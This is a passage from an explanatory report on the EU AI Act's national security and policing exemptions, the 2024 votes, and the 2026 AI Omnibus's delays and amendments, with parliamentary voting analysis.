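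Including private companies is harder to justify on that ground. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The Court held that governments are exempt from EU law on national security grounds only when they act without private companies. Vogiatzoglou argues that the carve-out does not follow this ruling, so a future ruling could narrow the carve-out.

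Amnesty International and its partners feared that governments could invoke national security to introduce mass biometric surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. They saw no clear national procedure for checking whether a threat was real. Vogiatzoglou shares some of that concern but expects practical limits. A system that police also use must comply with the Act, and data protection law still applies when the data come from a private company. A separate version for intelligence services may also be unprofitable for developers.

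### One tool and three users

Suppose a company sells software that watches a person's face on video and estimates whether the person is stressed or lying.

An employer who uses emotion recognition AI to monitor call-centre staff breaks the law. The staff's consent would make no difference because, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes, the ban has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

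A border guard may use the same software to judge whether an asylum seeker's story is true, if other EU or national law permits it. The Act then treats the software as high-risk, and the supplier must show that it meets the Act's requirements. The border authority must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in the closed section of the database and have trained staff oversee it. The authority must also normally tell the asylum seeker about the software, except where the law permits its use to detect crime. Parliament's mandate would have banned this use.

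An intelligence service that uses the software only for national security has none of these duties, and neither does a contractor working for it. The state is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. If the supplier also sells the same product to border guards, the supplier must meet the high-risk requirements for it.

### How authorities use the exceptions

Comparing the texts shows what authorities may do, but not how often they will do it or how strictly judges will examine their requests. Member states decide whether to allow live identification at all, and their laws can determine when police may skip the two-person check. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that even the bans in Article 5 require a case-by-case assessment.

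The Act will produce some evidence about live identification. Police must notify the national data protection authority of each use, and the Commission must publish annual reports based on national figures. Police must also report each year to national authorities on identification from recorded footage, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the results. The Act requires no reports on systems used exclusively for national security, so evidence about those will have to come from courts, national oversight bodies and journalists.

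## The votes, entry into force and what has happened to the terms since

### The votes of 2024

The December deal was provisional, so governments and Parliament still had to approve the finished text. The member states' ambassadors endorsed it on 2 February 2024, and Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024) reports that all 27 countries gave preliminary approval. Parliament's committees on the internal market and civil liberties followed on 13 February. They voted 71 to 8 in favour, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The full Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 21 May.

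In March, 129 S&D members voted for the Act, none voted against, one abstained and ten did not vote, according to HowTheyVote.eu's compilation of the European Parliament's roll call. No other group was as united. Six Greens voted against the Act, as did 21 of the 29 members of The Left who took part.

The roll call is good evidence that the S&D Group accepted the deal as a whole, but poor evidence of members' views on any particular exemption, because Parliament voted on the agreement as a single text. A member who objected to the national security exemption could vote against it only by also voting against the bans and the rules on foundation models. Most members of both the Greens and the far-right Identity and Democracy group voted in favour, although their speakers had wanted opposite things on migration and policing.

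Before the final vote on Parliament's mandate in June 2023, by contrast, members voted separately on more than two dozen amendments and clauses, which HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists. One vote was on the clause about live biometric identification, and another was on an amendment to the clause excluding military AI. How a member voted on these is a better guide to their views on the exemptions than either final vote.

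The final agreement received 24 more votes in favour than the mandate and 18 more against, while abstentions fell by almost half. The law kept its majority despite the concessions on policing.

### What has applied since 2025

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules were to apply in stages. The bans and the AI literacy duty would start on 2 February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most other rules, including those for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment and border control, would follow on 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, would apply from 2 August 2027.

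The bans started on time, but the chapter on penalties applied only from August 2025, according to Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a guide from Parliament's research service. So for the first six months, an employer who used emotion recognition on staff was breaking the law but could not be fined under the Act.

Police still need a national law to use live facial recognition, since the start of the bans did not itself authorise it. The national security exemption needed no starting date because the Act does not cover that work.

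The duties on general-purpose models also started on time, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaches in the first year. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. These duties have survived better than the other gains the S&D Group announced in December 2023.

For general-purpose models, the Commission recommends a voluntary code of practice instead of an official European technical standard, which it had not requested by October 2026. Developers who follow such a standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act, but the code does not create the same presumption, according to Marcelin. Unlike under the self-regulation that Benifei rejected in 2023, developers who ignore the code still have binding duties and now risk fines.

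### Why the EU amended the Act

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, before the main high-risk rules had started to apply. In May 2023, it had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for technical standards that would show companies how to meet those rules, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Maria Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a parliamentary briefing, also mentions delays in naming the national authorities that would enforce the Act.

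The first of the standards, on quality management, did not appear until October 2026, so there was a practical case for more time, whatever part lobbying also played. The Greens and The Left were unconvinced. They said in the plenary debate that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

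The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March. Their negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, after nine hours of talks. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation bears the date 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. That was six days before the rules for listed high-risk uses would have started. (Marcelin dates the adoption to 29 May, which must be an error because neither institution had yet held its final vote.)

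The table shows the position of the main terms in early December 2026.

| Term | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | 2 August 2026 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Duty to inform workers about high-risk AI | 2 August 2026 | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | In force, with weaker wording |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
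| Original list of bans | 2 February 2025 | In force and unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | In force; older systems had until 2 December 2026 |
| Authorisation for police searches of recorded footage | 2 August 2026 | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for border and asylum authorities | 2 August 2026 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| National security carve-out | None | Unchanged |

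### Impact assessments and information for workers

The Omnibus delays the application of three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses. These sections contain the fundamental rights impact assessment and the employer's duty to inform workers, two of the gains the S&D Group announced in its December 2023 release.

A bank that uses AI for credit scoring can therefore wait another 16 months before it has to assess the effects on its customers' rights. It will then be able to reuse relevant parts of the assessment that data protection law already requires. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) contains this change, which should save some paperwork without removing any of the questions the bank has to answer.

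The wording of the duty to inform workers has not changed. An employer who introduces software to rank job applicants or rate staff will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives, but only from December 2027. Some employers may escape the duty for longer because of a grace period for older products. If a company has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling that model without new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. The delay gives suppliers more time to get products on the market before the rules start and so qualify for the grace period. Public authorities' older systems, however, must comply by August 2030.

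The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery law, as Germany had demanded. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. Those requirements come from the parts of the AI Act that bind manufacturers, and they do not include the duty to inform workers. A factory that installs a machine with an AI safety component will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to tell its workers, though national labour law may still require it to.

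EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argues that AI in machinery can affect the pace of work, how tasks are allocated and how staff are monitored, and that machinery law is not designed for such risks. The objection is strongest for the machine's own safety functions. Software that assigns tasks based on workers' behaviour, or monitors their performance, is listed separately as high-risk, so it should stay under the AI Act.

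The Omnibus does not restore the clause on consulting unions that Parliament wanted in 2023, and it is not the separate law on AI at work that Benifei called for after the December deal.

### AI literacy

The literacy duty had applied for almost 18 months when the Omnibus changed it. The original article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new article, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they do not have to guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual.

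Companies still have to do something, such as offer training. But it would be harder to show that a company had broken the new rule, because the law no longer requires companies to aim for a sufficient level of knowledge. The S&D Group said in 2023 that providers would have to "ensure" literacy, but "ensure" no longer describes their duty.

The recitals cite the burden on smaller companies as a reason for the change. In return, the Commission and the member states must help companies meet the duty, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

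### Gains that the Omnibus left alone or strengthened

The Omnibus keeps all the bans from 2024 and adds two, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI that produces realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, and the other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* connects the first ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A supplier breaks the new rules if its system is intended to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the supplier has no adequate safeguards.

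European supervision is also stronger. The AI Office, which Benifei had called a first step, is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It can inspect premises and impose fines. The Omnibus also gives the Commission power to supervise AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines.

Providers that exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules must still register it in the EU database, a safeguard that the original proposal would have removed but Parliament and the Council kept. Providers now have to supply less information, however, and EDRi warns that this will make wrong decisions harder for researchers and affected people to detect.

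The right to an explanation, which the S&D Group highlighted in March 2024, is not in the three postponed sections. But it applies to decisions based on high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

### Policing, migration and national security

The Omnibus amends other paragraphs of Article 2 but does not change the national security exemption. It also does not change the article that lets police, border and asylum authorities skip the two-person check on biometric matches. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), an official summary of the changes, mentions no new exemption for these authorities.

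They nevertheless benefit from the delay, because most of their remaining duties are high-risk duties. For example, a border guard may use software to judge whether an asylum seeker is lying. Until December 2027, the Act does not require the guard's authority to assess the effects on fundamental rights or arrange trained human oversight, or the supplier to meet the high-risk requirements.

The delay also postpones the rule that police must request authorisation to search recorded footage for a suspect or convicted person. Parliament had gained most over the Council's December 2023 paper in this part of the policing deal. Data protection law still restricts such searches. The safeguards for live identification already apply because they are in the article on bans.

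The stronger AI Office also changes little in law enforcement and border management. National authorities remain responsible for supervising AI in those areas, as Agence Europe noted when the negotiators reached their deal.

### The S&D Group's position on the Omnibus

The S&D Group had opposed the direction of the reform before the Commission published it. In a letter of 11 November 2025, *Safeguarding Europe's Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus*, the group warned Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, of "deregulation and weakening" of the EU's digital laws. The letter concerned a wider package of changes as well as the AI Act.

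The group had less influence over these negotiations than in 2023. Parliament's two rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari of the centre-right European People's Party and Michael McNamara of Renew. The institutions' positions had also partly reversed. Kokalari said Parliament had wanted to move 12 product laws out of the AI Act's main regime, but the Council accepted only the one on machinery.

In the final vote on 16 June, 114 S&D members voted for the Omnibus, 4 voted against it, 11 abstained and 7 did not vote, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The group still clearly supported it, but 15 members voted against it or abstained, compared with one in March 2024.

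Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, reports that the French Socialists largely abstained and even voted against the text in the decisive vote. At most four of them can have voted against it, since only four members of the whole S&D Group did.

Parliament passed the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen from 569 votes in March, when Parliament adopted its negotiating position. Most of the abstentions came from three groups to the right of the European People's Party, and these groups complained that the Omnibus did not simplify the rules enough.

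As in March 2024, members had to accept or reject the agreement as a whole. The far-right Patriots for Europe group asked for a vote on amendments, but Parliament refused by 468 votes to 135. An S&D member could therefore have voted in favour despite disliking the delay, either to ban the intimate images or to avoid high-risk rules taking effect in August without the standards. Most Greens who took part voted for the Omnibus, even though their group had criticised the decision to reopen the Act.
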